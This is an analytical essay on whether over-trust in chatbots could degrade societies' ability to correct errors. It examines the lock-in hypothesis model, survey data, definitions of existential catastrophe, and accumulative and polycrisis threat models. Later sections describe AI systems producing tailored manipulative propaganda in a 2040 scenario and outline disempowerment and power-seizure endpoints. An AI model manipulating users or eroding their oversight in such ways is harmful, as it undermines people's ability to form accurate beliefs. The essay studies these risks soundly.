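# Could misplaced trust in conversational AI become a catastrophic risk? The assumptions and how to assess them

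## What is being claimed, and the terms it needs

Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, are programs that answer people in dialogue. They run on large language models, software that learns patterns from enormous amounts of text and uses them to produce new text. The best-known chatbot is OpenAI's ChatGPT, and its large rivals include Google's Gemini and Meta AI. People use them to tidy up an email or plan a week of dinners. People also ask chatbots what a lump in the neck might be, or whether a story about a candidate is true, and some of the answers are wrong.

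Some researchers worry that misplaced trust in conversational AI could do lasting damage to whole societies. Many people and institutions might come to form their important beliefs through a few chatbots, trust them too much, and lose the ability to notice or repair the errors that follow. Suppose a health ministry drafts its guidance on a drug with the same chatbot that doctors consult and that patients use to check what their doctors tell them. If the chatbot is wrong about the drug, the ministry, doctors and patients will all agree, and their agreement will look like confirmation. In the most alarming version of the claim, errors like this, repeated across medicine, law, news and government for long enough, lead to a catastrophe, perhaps a permanent one.

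Nobody has observed that outcome, and no study measures it. The claim combines six assumptions, some much easier to test than others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) breaks AI disaster scenarios into steps and points out that evidence for one step does not necessarily support the whole scenario. For slow-moving harms, the evidence is thin at most steps. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), which reports a series of randomised trials, describes the empirical work on gradual AI risks as limited, especially at the level of the individual.

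### Calibrated trust, over-trust and under-trust

A person's trust in a source is calibrated when it matches how reliable the source is on the question at hand. Someone who relies on a chatbot for French grammar and doubts it on the dose of a rare drug may be well calibrated on both. Over-trust means accepting answers more readily than their accuracy warrants. Under-trust is the opposite mistake, and it also does harm.

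Take a chatbot that gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and four people who treat those answers differently.

| What the user does | False beliefs | True answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 10 | 0 |
| Rejects 7 of the wrong answers and 5 of the right ones | 3 | 5 |
| Accepts 90 answers picked at random (on average) | 9 | 9 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 90 |

The user who accepts everything over-trusts the chatbot, and the user who rejects everything under-trusts it. The selective user in the second row accepts 88 answers, of which 85, or about 97%, are right. The random accepter's overall level of trust, 90%, exactly matches the chatbot's accuracy, but this doesn't help, because only luck determines whether the answers this user rejects are the wrong ones. So users have to calibrate their trust question by question, and a survey that asks people how much they trust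 chatbots in general cannot show whether they trust them too much.

Whether the selective user does better than the one who accepts everything also depends on how bad a missed truth is compared with a false belief. If the two are equally bad, the selective user makes 8 mistakes against the other's 10, and stays ahead until a missed truth is 1.4 times as bad as a false belief. A false belief is probably far worse than a missed truth when it concerns a drug dose, but it hardly matters when it concerns where to park.

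Suppose the chatbot improves until 99 answers in 100 are right, while the selective user still catches seven in ten wrong answers and rejects one in 18 right ones. Per 100 answers, a user who accepts everything takes on one false belief. The selective user misses five or six true answers to avoid, on average, 0.7 of a false one. This kind of checking is no longer worthwhile, and people might sensibly do less of it. Better chatbots may therefore not solve the problem, because fewer people would be in the habit of looking for the errors that remain.

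There are reasons to expect people to over-trust chatbots in particular. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that readers take fluent, fitting language as a sign of understanding because it ordinarily comes from people who mean something by it. Readers may do this even when they know the other party is a machine. Freire and colleagues call this linguistic pareidolia, after the habit of seeing faces in clouds, and think it leads people to treat a chatbot as they would a friend or a trusted expert. Their paper is a conceptual review, so it gives reasons to expect over-trust but doesn't measure how much there is. Research on human decisions with AI tools uses a related term, automation bias, for accepting a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. According to *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills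 in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026), restoring a critical attitude requires deliberate friction, such as prompts that make the user stop and reflect.

### Epistemic degradation

Epistemic degradation is a decline in a society's ability to form accurate beliefs, reason well and correct its errors, whereas over-trust concerns a person and a source. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes similar risks to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs, and names three mechanisms. AI can persuade and manipulate people. It encourages cognitive offloading, which means handing a tool mental work that one would otherwise do oneself. And people and AI systems can repeatedly draw on each other's output until the range of ideas in circulation narrows. Yang and colleagues also think AI could improve collective reasoning more than any earlier tool, though not by default.

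The important word in the definition is "ability". A society can hold many false beliefs and still be able to correct them. Most geologists rejected continental drift for about fifty years after Alfred Wegener proposed it in 1912, until evidence from the sea floor persuaded them. Another society could have beliefs that are 99% right because its chatbots are, but have nobody who could tell if the chatbots went wrong. It would hold fewer false beliefs than the first society but cope worse with a surprise.

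*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) helps explain how one person's habit could become a social condition. A person offloads a belief when they hold it mainly because an AI system endorsed it, or keep it because the system continues to affirm it. The paper distinguishes local offloading, which affects only a single belief or decision, from offloading that spreads through a network of beliefs. For example, accepting a chatbot's answer about which shop to visit affects little else, but accepting its answer about whether a vaccine is safe can change what a person thinks of doctors, health agencies and the newspapers that quote them.

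Institutions can also degrade. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) lists dangers including opaque decision-making, a shift of authority to the companies that provide the models, and institutions becoming less accurate in how they take in and respond to what the public wants. Degradation can occur without everyone coming to believe the same thing. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) raises the possibility of epistemic silos, in which a personalised assistant keeps each user away from unfamiliar views. Errors that vary from person to person would need different remedies from errors that everyone shares.

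### How many people use chatbots, and for what

More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week and over 100 million pay for it, according to figures OpenAI gave at a press briefing on 2 December 2026. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports this, citing Business Insider. OpenAI was already giving the 1.2 billion figure in September. Weekly users grew quickly, from 100 million in November 2023 to 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese report that collects the company's announcements.

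The claim also requires that a few chatbots account for most use. When ChatGPT had a little over 900 million weekly users, OpenAI stated that people spent four times as long in it as in all other AI apps combined, or four-fifths of the total. OpenAI has an obvious interest in reporting a high share. The figure is also hard to reconcile with another in the same passage, that people spent four times as long in ChatGPT as in the next-largest app. Both can be true only if that app accounts for nearly all the remaining time. Google and Meta each report around a billion monthly users, though TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* warns that monthly counts are not comparable with weekly ones. The same person can also appear in all three companies' counts. Even so, "a few chatbots" looks like a fair description of the market.

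The "important beliefs" part of the claim is harder to establish, since a weekly user may have asked only one question about a recipe. The best figures are for news. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents use chatbots for news weekly, up from 7% a year earlier. The share is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% of respondents call AI their main source of news, so for now most people who get news from a chatbot also get it elsewhere. The data come from an online survey that the University of Oxford describes as covering almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Press Gazette notes that the share using chatbots for news weekly is not rising in the UK and the US.

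These findings about news don't carry over to health or politics. People may be far more willing to ask a chatbot about a symptom than about a headline, or less willing, and a survey about news doesn't measure this. The Reuters Institute finds that chatbot use for news is higher among people on the far left (16%) and far right (15%), which it links to their greater interest in news. But these figures don't measure how many people ask a chatbot how to vote.

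Only 20% of respondents say they trust news from chatbots, while 37% say they trust most news most of the time. Trust in news from chatbots is 44% among people who use chatbots and 17% among those who don't. Whether 44% is too high depends on how accurate the answers are and whether those users trust the right ones. Two other findings bear more directly on the claim. A third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to judge how reliable a news source is, so they rely on the chatbot even when checking a source. And in 27 markets where 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, 4% of respondents say they always or often click through to the original source. That is about four in nine users, though people tend to overstate good habits when asked about them. Those who do click through are more likely than users of search engines to say they want to verify what they read, which is mildly reassuring.

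### Four levels of severity

Discussions of this risk slide easily from a bad answer to the end of civilisation, so it helps to keep four levels apart.

- **Harm to individuals:** someone follows a wrong answer and takes a dangerous dose of a medicine.
- **Serious social harm:** a country's health service works from mistaken guidance for several years and thousands of people die before anyone corrects it.
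- **Global catastrophe:** a pandemic kills tens of millions more than it otherwise would, because governments and citizens across the world relied on the same bad advice. Civilisation recovers.
- **Existential catastrophe:** humanity loses its long-term prospects, whether or not anyone survives.

The first three differ in scale, but the fourth, existential catastrophe, requires something more. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) compares the usual definitions, which come from the philosophers Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom. Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Bostrom defines it as the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Greaves regards the two as essentially equivalent. Ord doesn't mention extinction separately because it destroys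 potential anyway, and he intends the loss to be permanent, although his wording doesn't say so.

"Potential" is vague, and Greaves suggests putting expected value in its place, that is, the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Let V be the value of the future, C the event under discussion, and X the immediate and painless extinction of humanity. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

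E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

Here "if C" means supposing that C happens and following its effects, and α is some large fraction; Greaves mentions 90% but finds 50% reasonable too. If the expected value of the future is 100, extinction is 0, and α is 50%, an event meets the definition only if more than 50 is lost. Suppose reliance on chatbots left every later generation permanently 5% worse off. The loss would be irreversible, but at 5 it would fall far short. Now suppose it caused twenty ruinous years followed by full recovery, in a future of ten thousand equally valuable years. The loss would be about 0.2, which also falls short, even though the event would be a global catastrophe by any ordinary standard.

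"Catastrophic" and "irreversible" are therefore separate tests, and an argument can pass one without passing the other. Greaves illustrates catastrophe without permanence with a deliberately unrealistic case, in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all in torment, after which things return to normal. The loss of value could equal that of extinction, yet nothing permanent has happened, so anyone who wants to exclude such a case has to add permanence as a condition. *AI Is an Existential Threat*, a 2023 essay in Scientific American, gives an example of permanence without catastrophe. It argues that people who hand their judgements to algorithms will gradually lose the capacity to make them. Its author expects the species to survive this but human life to be poorer for it.

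A catastrophe can count as irreversible even if there is a small chance of escape. Greaves describes a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of ever falling, and thinks it should still count as an existential catastrophe. In another of her cases, a dictatorship has locked itself in for ever, but only its inner circle knows, and everyone else still reasonably hopes to overthrow it. The catastrophe happened at the takeover, whatever people believe. This matters for misplaced trust in AI because a society that had lost the ability to notice its errors would struggle to notice that loss. Public confidence that mistakes still get corrected is therefore weak evidence that they do.

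Over-trust could reach the fourth level without killing anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki list three existential endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent human disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose any real influence over civilisation's direction. Disempowerment can happen without an acute disaster, as people gradually delegate more. But delegation alone is not enough, because people can still turn back as long as they keep the right to decide, alternatives to switch to, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

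### Three views of the danger

Few people in this debate doubt that chatbots can mislead individuals, but they disagree about how much further the harm could go. Some researchers fear that societies will come to share false beliefs, or bad values, so firmly that ordinary correction stops working and the mistake becomes permanent. Others, including Yang and colleagues, are more concerned that weakened judgement would leave humanity less able to handle dangers of every kind, whether or not they come from AI. Sceptics think the danger is overstated, because errors differ, people learn whom to trust, and even a real loss of skill or judgement falls far short of a catastrophe.

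## The view that shared false beliefs could become permanent

Companies train chatbots on what people write and on which answers people prefer. People pick up beliefs from chatbots and repeat them, and some of what they write becomes training data for the next version. If each side's output counts as new evidence for the other, confidence in a belief can grow with each cycle even though nobody has found out anything new. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this loop will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs and hold them so confidently that opposing evidence hardly changes their minds.

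They call this lock-in. Their example of a false belief is geocentrism, the idea that the Sun and planets circle the Earth. On moral questions, where there may be no measurable truth, they worry about harmful values and mention slavery and racism. In a summary for lay readers, Qiu and colleagues warn of damage to "our ability to correct widely held misbeliefs", which means the same thing as epistemic degradation.

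The argument is worrying because very little has to go wrong for shared false beliefs to become permanent. Nobody has to lie, and the chatbot can be as accurate as its users. Each person updates their beliefs in a way that would be reasonable if the chatbot were an independent source.

### How confidence goes round

Qiu and colleagues turn the argument into a mathematical model. Its N agents are one chatbot and N − 1 users, all estimating the same unknown number μ, such as the safe daily dose of a drug. In every round, each agent takes a measurement of μ that is right on average but has an independent random error of variance σ².

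Each agent keeps two running beliefs. The private belief μ̂ is the average of the agent's own measurements. Its precision p is one divided by its variance and indicates how much confidence the belief deserves. After t rounds, p = t/σ². The aggregate belief ν̂, with precision q, also includes what the agent has learned from others. Agents see one another's aggregate beliefs but not the measurements behind them.

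Trust enters through a grid of numbers W, the trust matrix. Its entry for agents i and j is the factor by which i multiplies the confidence that j reports. At 0, i ignores j. At 0.5, i treats j's belief as half as precise as j claims, and at 1, i takes the claim at face value. Beliefs then change by two rules:

q(t+1) = p(t+1) + W q(t)

ν̂(t+1) ⊙ q(t+1) = μ̂(t+1) ⊙ p(t+1) + W (ν̂(t) ⊙ q(t))

Each letter except W stands for a list with one entry per agent, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. An agent's new confidence is the confidence its own measurements warrant plus the trusted part of the other agents' confidence. Its new belief is the average of the corresponding beliefs, weighted by confidence.

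In the chatbot version of the model, users don't talk to one another. Each user trusts the chatbot to degree λ₂, and the chatbot's training gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁. Both rules would be correct if the beliefs were independent, but the chatbot's belief already contains the user's own belief from earlier rounds. The user counts that earlier belief again and passes the result back to the chatbot, which spreads it to all the other users.

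What follows depends on whether a trip round the loop enlarges confidence or shrinks it. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group fails to converge on the truth, with probability 1, when

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

At or below this threshold, the group converges on the truth with probability 1. For other networks of agents, the test is whether the spectral radius of W, its long-run growth factor per round, exceeds 1. (As printed, the theorem refers to the private averages μ̂, but these always approach the truth, and the proof concerns the aggregate beliefs ν̂.)

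With 100 users, values of λ₁ and λ₂ just above 0.1 are enough, which Qiu and colleagues call a relatively weak condition. They warn in a footnote against taking the condition literally to mean that almost any trust would be enough with a billion users, because people give each member of a larger group less weight. For example, a poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a conversation with five friends.

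The product (N − 1)λ₁ can be read as the combined weight of all the users in the chatbot's training. If that weight is 2, lock-in requires λ₂ to be above 0.5, whether there are a hundred users or a billion.

### A case with four users

This example has one chatbot and four users, with σ² = 1, λ₁ = 0.5 and a safe dose of 10 milligrams. By chance, all five agents measure 11 in the first round. Every later measurement is exactly 10. The table compares users who accept the chatbot's stated confidence in full with users who count only a quarter of it.

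| | λ₂ = 1 | λ₂ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ | 2 | 0.5 |
| User's belief after 10 rounds | 10.31 | 10.12 |
| User's belief after 20 rounds | 10.29 | 10.06 |
| User's belief after 100 rounds | 10.29 | 10.01 |
| User's confidence after 20 rounds, in measurements | 7,121 | 45 |
| Share of that confidence from the user's own measurements | 0.3% | 45% |

By round 20 the five agents have taken 100 measurements in total, but the trusting users are as confident as if they had seen 7,121. Their confidence doubles about every two rounds, while the agents add only five measurements a round. Later measurements therefore have less and less influence, and the error from the first round never fully disappears.

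A belief counts as false in this model if it doesn't converge exactly on μ, and 10.29 may well be a harmless error. The loop roughly preserves the average error of the first few rounds, which is large here only because all five agents made the same mistake. If a million users err independently, their errors mostly cancel before the loop can amplify them. Unless the chatbot itself has an error, the group then becomes far too confident in a nearly correct answer. So lasting overconfidence is easy to produce under the theorem, but a large shared false belief also requires initial errors in the same direction.

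### Simulated people

To see whether something similar happens with opinions in ordinary language, Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to simulate 100 people. Each simulated person began with an opinion on a question from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of a view. The questions included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by staying on the US Supreme Court after a second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", also GPT-4.1-Nano, whose opinion came from the group's, and then revised their views.

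Qiu and colleagues tried four questions, and opinions converged on each of them over 200 rounds. Another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, and the groups ended near 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg question, opinions started in two camps, with an average near 0.5, and ended clustered around 0.9. Some simulated people switched sides completely. Qiu and colleagues report that groups also ended at an extreme in eight runs with different topics and starting opinions.

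The simulations show that such a loop can erase disagreement, but they can't show that it produces falsehoods, because none of these questions has a checkable answer. The set-up also encourages convergence on an extreme. The instructions to the simulated people described the authority as having expertise, ruled out calling the issue complex, and required an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words. And 100 copies of one small model probably resemble one another more than 100 people do.

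### Real conversations

WildChat is a collection of real conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 of them, from 167,062 users over a year. The users talked to versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. If the hypothesis is right, the ideas in users' messages should become less diverse over time, and this decline should worsen when the site switches to a version trained on newer human data.

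To measure diversity, they used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts, such as "climate change", from the conversations. They arranged these in a tree, with broad groups at the top and specific concepts at the tips, and concentrated on the 2.5% most closely tied to morality, politics or religion. Now pick two concepts at random from users' messages and find the smallest branch that contains both. Closely related concepts share a small branch. If the whole tree holds |T| concepts and the shared branch holds |B|, then

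lineage diversity = 1 − log E(|T| / |B|) / log |T|

where E is the average over random pairs. The measure is 1 when the concepts are unrelated and 0 when they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, if every pair shared a branch of a thousand, it would be 0.5.

Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo. The evidence from switches between model versions is stronger. Qiu and colleagues fitted one curve to the data before each switch and another to the data after it, and tested whether the slope changed abruptly. Most other influences change gradually, so an abrupt change suggests that the switch contributed. The slope for lineage diversity fell at all three switches for which they had data. Other measures of diversity broadly agreed at two of these switches but were mixed at the last GPT-3.5-turbo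 update, where the slope for one measure rose.

They also followed the most active 1% of users, adjusting for the date, the language, how each person used the site and other differences. All six measures of diversity fell with each update, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The decline in their main measure, lineage diversity of value-laden concepts, was not quite significant (p = 0.07, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). The raw units mean little, so the declines are easier to judge as fractions of the standard deviation of the variation that the analysis leaves unexplained. The two significant declines were each about a seventh per update, and the decline in the main measure was about an eighth. The decline in one of the other measures was practically zero.

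Qiu and colleagues claim only partial support for the hypothesis. The results differ between models and measures, other events could have coincided with the updates, and they say they aren't certain why diversity dropped. One alternative explanation is that a new version was better at certain tasks and attracted more messages about them. The data also show which topics people raised but not what they believed about them, so someone who asked only about abortion law could hold any view on it.

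Other evidence on diversity is also divided. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) describes an emerging consensus that widespread use of language models makes ideas more alike, even as individuals become more productive. But *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024) reports a large experiment in which seeing AI-generated ideas made groups' ideas more diverse, though it didn't make individuals more creative.

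### AI as producer, mediator and receiver

In the Bayesian model, beliefs reach people only when they consult the chatbot. *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with several of the same authors, describes AI more broadly as a producer, mediator and receiver of information. For instance, a chatbot might write a news item, another system might summarise it for readers, and a third might learn from their comments. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* describes a loop in which AI systems report news that other AI systems then take in and spread. People who never use a chatbot could therefore still pick up a belief that began in one.

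This makes it harder to escape the loop by abstaining or to find an independent source. However, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), which similarly treats AI as generating, transmitting and selecting culture, points out that people also select among AI systems. He and colleagues think early intervention may reverse the dangerous outcomes that could arise once social forces amplify hidden influences in AI development.

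### Would it last?

In the model, new evidence does not break a lock-in, even though it arrives in every round forever, because confidence within the loop grows exponentially while the evidence grows only linearly.

But the model's users never ask why their own measurements disagree with what they believe. After 1,000 rounds, a trusting user in the four-user case has a private average of 10.001 milligrams, accurate to about 0.03, yet firmly believes the value is about 10.29. Anyone who compared the two would see that something was wrong. If the users noticed this after round 20 and cut their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 0.25, their accumulated confidence would fall, and by round 40 they would believe 10.04. Recovery takes longer the later it starts, with these numbers about one round of lower trust for every round of lock-in, but the lock-in is irreversible only while trust stays above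 the threshold.

Qiu and colleagues extend their result to trust that varies between users and changes slowly over time. They multiply each user's trust in the chatbot by the weight that training gives that user, and add up the products. If the total always exceeds 1 by at least some fixed margin, lock-in still follows. A few sceptics therefore don't prevent lock-in or escape it. Even someone with a hundredth of everyone else's trust in the chatbot eventually succumbs, because a hundredth of an exponentially growing number also grows exponentially. Real sceptics, however, would probably trust a source less as its confidence became absurd.

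Some evidence suggests that people are less predictable than the agents in such models. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) uses data from an experiment in which people judged news stories with the help of an AI credibility signal. The signal swayed them significantly. Perfectly calibrated Bayesian agents would be expected to form an immediate cascade, each following those before, but the participants' behaviour departed from this pattern.

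Anyone arguing for permanence therefore has to explain why trust would stay high while contrary evidence piled up. Perhaps people would stop gathering their own evidence. The model is optimistic in assuming that they never stop, since a user who also relies on the chatbot for checking has nothing to compare it with. Moral beliefs raise a different difficulty, because there may be no measurement that could contradict the consensus. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't derive from human beliefs could counteract the loop, and they call how these interact with it an open problem. Their simulations introduced no new evidence during the 200 rounds. They say they want to study the effect of doing so, because lock-in requires people both to agree and to find it hard to take in evidence.

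Competition between chatbots would also make lock-in harder, at least if the chatbots learned from different people. If 100 users were divided equally among four separate chatbots, λ₁ and λ₂ would have to exceed 0.2 instead of 0.1 for lock-in to occur. The four groups would also settle on different errors, and anyone who used two of the chatbots might notice that they disagreed. Much of this protection would disappear if the companies trained their models on the same text or on one another's output.

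Qiu and colleagues don't analyse competition directly, but they discuss chatbots tailored to each user. They argue that personalisation would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. This is correct but incomplete. With a single user, the condition becomes λ₁λ₂ > 1, which is much stricter than the condition for a crowd, and people in separate chambers would have no reason to share the same false belief.

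A rival model makes the harm depend on how companies design their systems. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, also have an AI system learn from people's beliefs and feed the result back to them. In their model people talk to one another too. Everyone receives one piece of evidence at the start and none afterwards, and the population ends up agreeing with or without AI. Acemoglu and colleagues measure how far the final consensus lies from the average of everyone's original evidence, and ask whether AI narrows the gap. The AI system's output a changes by the rule

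a(t+1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) m(t)

where m is the average of people's current beliefs, weighted by their share of the training data, and a lower ρ means faster updating.

When ρ is below some value, meaning that updating is too fast, practically no choice of training weights reliably improves on having no AI if it is unclear how divided the society is and how much each group relies on the system. When updating is slow enough, some choices do. The weights also matter. If a majority group is twice the size of the minority and both rely on AI equally, AI is certain to worsen the consensus once the majority has more than 80% of the training weight, compared with its two-thirds share of the population.

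Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global system with several local ones, each trained on a single topic and relied on most by people who know that topic. The local systems improve learning on every topic, and replacing them with a global system worsens learning on at least one. This supports the concern about a few chatbots serving everyone, but it can't show that the resulting errors would survive contrary evidence, because no new evidence enters the model after the start.

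History offers only limited support for the idea that shared false beliefs could become permanent. Geocentrism and legal slavery each lasted for many centuries, but both ended. People who rejected them could draw on observations or moral traditions that the prevailing view didn't control. For a lock-in through AI to last longer, those outside sources would have to disappear or lose their influence, without anyone restoring them. Even a permanent false belief would be catastrophic only if it concerned something very important.

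## The view that weaker judgement makes other disasters more likely

A mistaken belief can do great harm even if it is temporary. If people misjudge a new virus in its first few months, or a rival's intentions during a nuclear crisis, disaster may strike before anyone corrects the mistake. Some researchers therefore think epistemic degradation matters mainly because it would weaken humanity's response to other dangers, such as wars, pandemics and AI itself. Yang and colleagues think this response may depend on how well institutions can work out what is true.

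The conditions for this are easier to meet than those for lock-in. It is enough for governments to act too late, or for the public to ignore good advice, at a critical moment, even if the errors don't last and people make different ones. But some other hazard has to cause the damage, so the size of the danger depends on how likely those hazards are and how much good judgement protects against them.

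### Adding to risks that already exist

Ord calls a condition of this kind a risk factor for existential catastrophe. It makes catastrophes from other causes more likely or worse without being one itself. In medicine, high blood pressure is a risk factor for strokes and heart attacks in the same sense.

Suppose that wars, pandemics and all other hazards together carry a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, and that poorer judgement raises this by a tenth, to 11%. Suppose also that the chance of false beliefs leading directly to such a catastrophe is 0.1%. The indirect route then adds one percentage point of risk, ten times as much as the direct one. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why someone who finds permanent lock-in far-fetched might still worry.

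The sum takes it for granted that judgement will get worse. If this is uncertain, then

added risk = chance that judgement worsens × proportional rise in other risks if it does × other risks

With other risks at 10%, the results vary widely.

| Chance that judgement worsens | Rise in other risks if it does | Added risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 1 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 2% | 0.1 |
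| 10% | 1% | 0.01 |

In the third row the indirect route is only as dangerous as the direct one, and in the fourth it is a tenth as dangerous. The added risk is smaller still if judgement makes no difference to some of the hazards. Poor judgement can't make a supervolcano erupt, for instance, but it could make the response worse.

This calculation may also count the same risk twice. Anyone who estimates the risk of nuclear war has presumably considered how well informed leaders will be, and perhaps the AI systems that will inform them. If so, the 10% already includes some of the extra percentage point. By the same calculation, if AI improved judgement enough to cut other risks by a tenth, it would lower the 10% by one percentage point.

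### How small harms could end in collapse

A risk factor makes a dangerous event more dangerous. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, goes further and argues that many small harms could gradually weaken society until a modest event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She calls this the accumulative hypothesis and contrasts it with the decisive hypothesis, in which an AI system far more capable than people suddenly destroys humanity or ruins its prospects. She compares the accumulation of harms to climate change, where individually minor emissions have a large combined effect.

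Her account draws on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex whole affect one another. It starts with a perturbation, such as a fault in one AI model, which spreads to other systems that depend on that model. These may enlarge the error or pass it back to where it began, so that the cycle repeats. Meanwhile, other AI systems cause trouble elsewhere in the economy, in politics or in the armed forces, and the troubles compound. As the damage mounts, society becomes worse at correcting itself and approaches a threshold, where a small trigger is enough to push it across. The early stages have real precedents. One trading error can set off a chain of automated trades, and the failure of one power station can spread through a grid.

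Kasirzadeh gives no equations, but a simple example shows how a threshold could arise. Suppose we measure the accumulated damage to a society's institutions in arbitrary units. Each year AI adds damage, and the society repairs a share of the total. That share is 20% when there is no damage and falls by half a percentage point for every unit of damage.

| New damage per year | Level at which damage settles | Smallest shock that prevents recovery |
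|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.875 | 15 | 10 |

With 1.5 units of new damage a year, the total settles at 10, because the society then repairs 15% of it, or 1.5 units, each year. It recovers from any shock smaller than 20. A larger shock pushes the total above 30, where repairs no longer keep up with new damage. If new damage rises by a quarter, to 1.875 units a year, any shock larger than 10 is enough to prevent recovery. Above 2 units a year, the total keeps growing even without a shock.

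The threshold exists only because damage reduces the society's ability to repair. If the society always repaired 20% of the total damage, there would be no threshold, and it would eventually recover from a shock of any size. Weaker judgement could plausibly slow repair, since people have to notice a failure and agree on its cause before they can fix it. Supporting this view therefore requires evidence that institutions get worse at correcting mistakes as mistakes accumulate, and evidence that chatbots mislead people doesn't establish this.

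Kasirzadeh doesn't say where the threshold lies. She lists things that could help to set one, including historical precedents and expert opinion, but leaves the task to others. She also says researchers still need to model the feedback and test their models against historical data and experiments. Some may object that her hypothesis is too complex to be useful, but she argues that the complexity helps because it shows what to monitor. She proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole system. Such a network could be useful even without a known threshold, but it would struggle to warn that one was near.

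Crossing a threshold also does not make collapse irreversible. In the example with 1.5 units a year, a shock of 22 raises the damage from 10 to 32. The damage then takes about 14 years to reach 40, where repair stops altogether. The society would recover if it prevented new damage at any point before then, though recovery would be slow if it waited until the end.

Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity going extinct or losing the ability to recover. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and quickly disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread fast, but much weaker evidence that the harm can be permanent, because civilisation survived and global connections also helped distribute vaccines.

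### A blackout in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, AI assistants help people make decisions and keep them company. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the world economy has split into rival blocs around the United States and China.

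Kasirzadeh describes manipulation that has made reasonable public debate almost impossible. In this account, AI systems produce propaganda tailored to each person and adapt it to their responses, and each success makes the next attempt easier. Kasirzadeh also describes epistemic insecurity, meaning that people can no longer rely on their usual ways of checking what is true. They can't tell synthetic documents from authentic ones, so official records and expert institutions lose their authority. In private life, a message that seems to come from a friend may be an imitation.

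The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. Billions of people lose electricity, financial markets collapse and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people divided and distrustful, which makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate a global response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

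In this story, manipulation and epistemic insecurity don't cause the blackout but make it harder to recover from, so they are risk factors in Ord's sense. How much they contribute is less clear, because an attack that cuts off power to billions would be a disaster even in a well-informed society. The general hypothesis requires a much smaller disturbance. To isolate the effect of weaker judgement, one would have to estimate how much better a society that still trusted accurate sources would do after the same attack.

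The scenario is also only loosely connected to misplaced trust in chatbots. Most of the manipulation is deliberate, and much of the damage comes from fake images and targeted propaganda. Chatbots that give trusting users wrong answers by mistake play almost no part. People could follow a chatbot's bad advice on, for instance, how to keep insulin safe without a refrigerator, but that would be a different scenario with much more local harms.

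### Harms that make one another worse

A polycrisis is a set of crises that interact and so do more harm together than they would separately. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) explores whether AI could cause one severe enough to be an existential catastrophe. He assumes a future that resembles the present in three respects. Many people and institutions share power, so no single actor can defy all the others. Change is rapid, but people can still keep up with it, at least with the help of AI tools. AI agents are common, but none pursues its goals without limit, as a machine does in the thought experiment where it takes over the world to make paperclips.

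These assumptions exclude the most familiar AI disasters from the start of the scenario, but they don't restrict how it can end. For example, if a polycrisis later allows one group to seize power, Bales counts that as a result of the model.

His argument consists of three claims:

- AI will cause many distinct harms, among them cyberattacks, disinformation, new weapons, accidents and unemployment.
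- These harms will interact and do much more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone.
- The combined damage will be large enough to cause, or amount to, an existential catastrophe.

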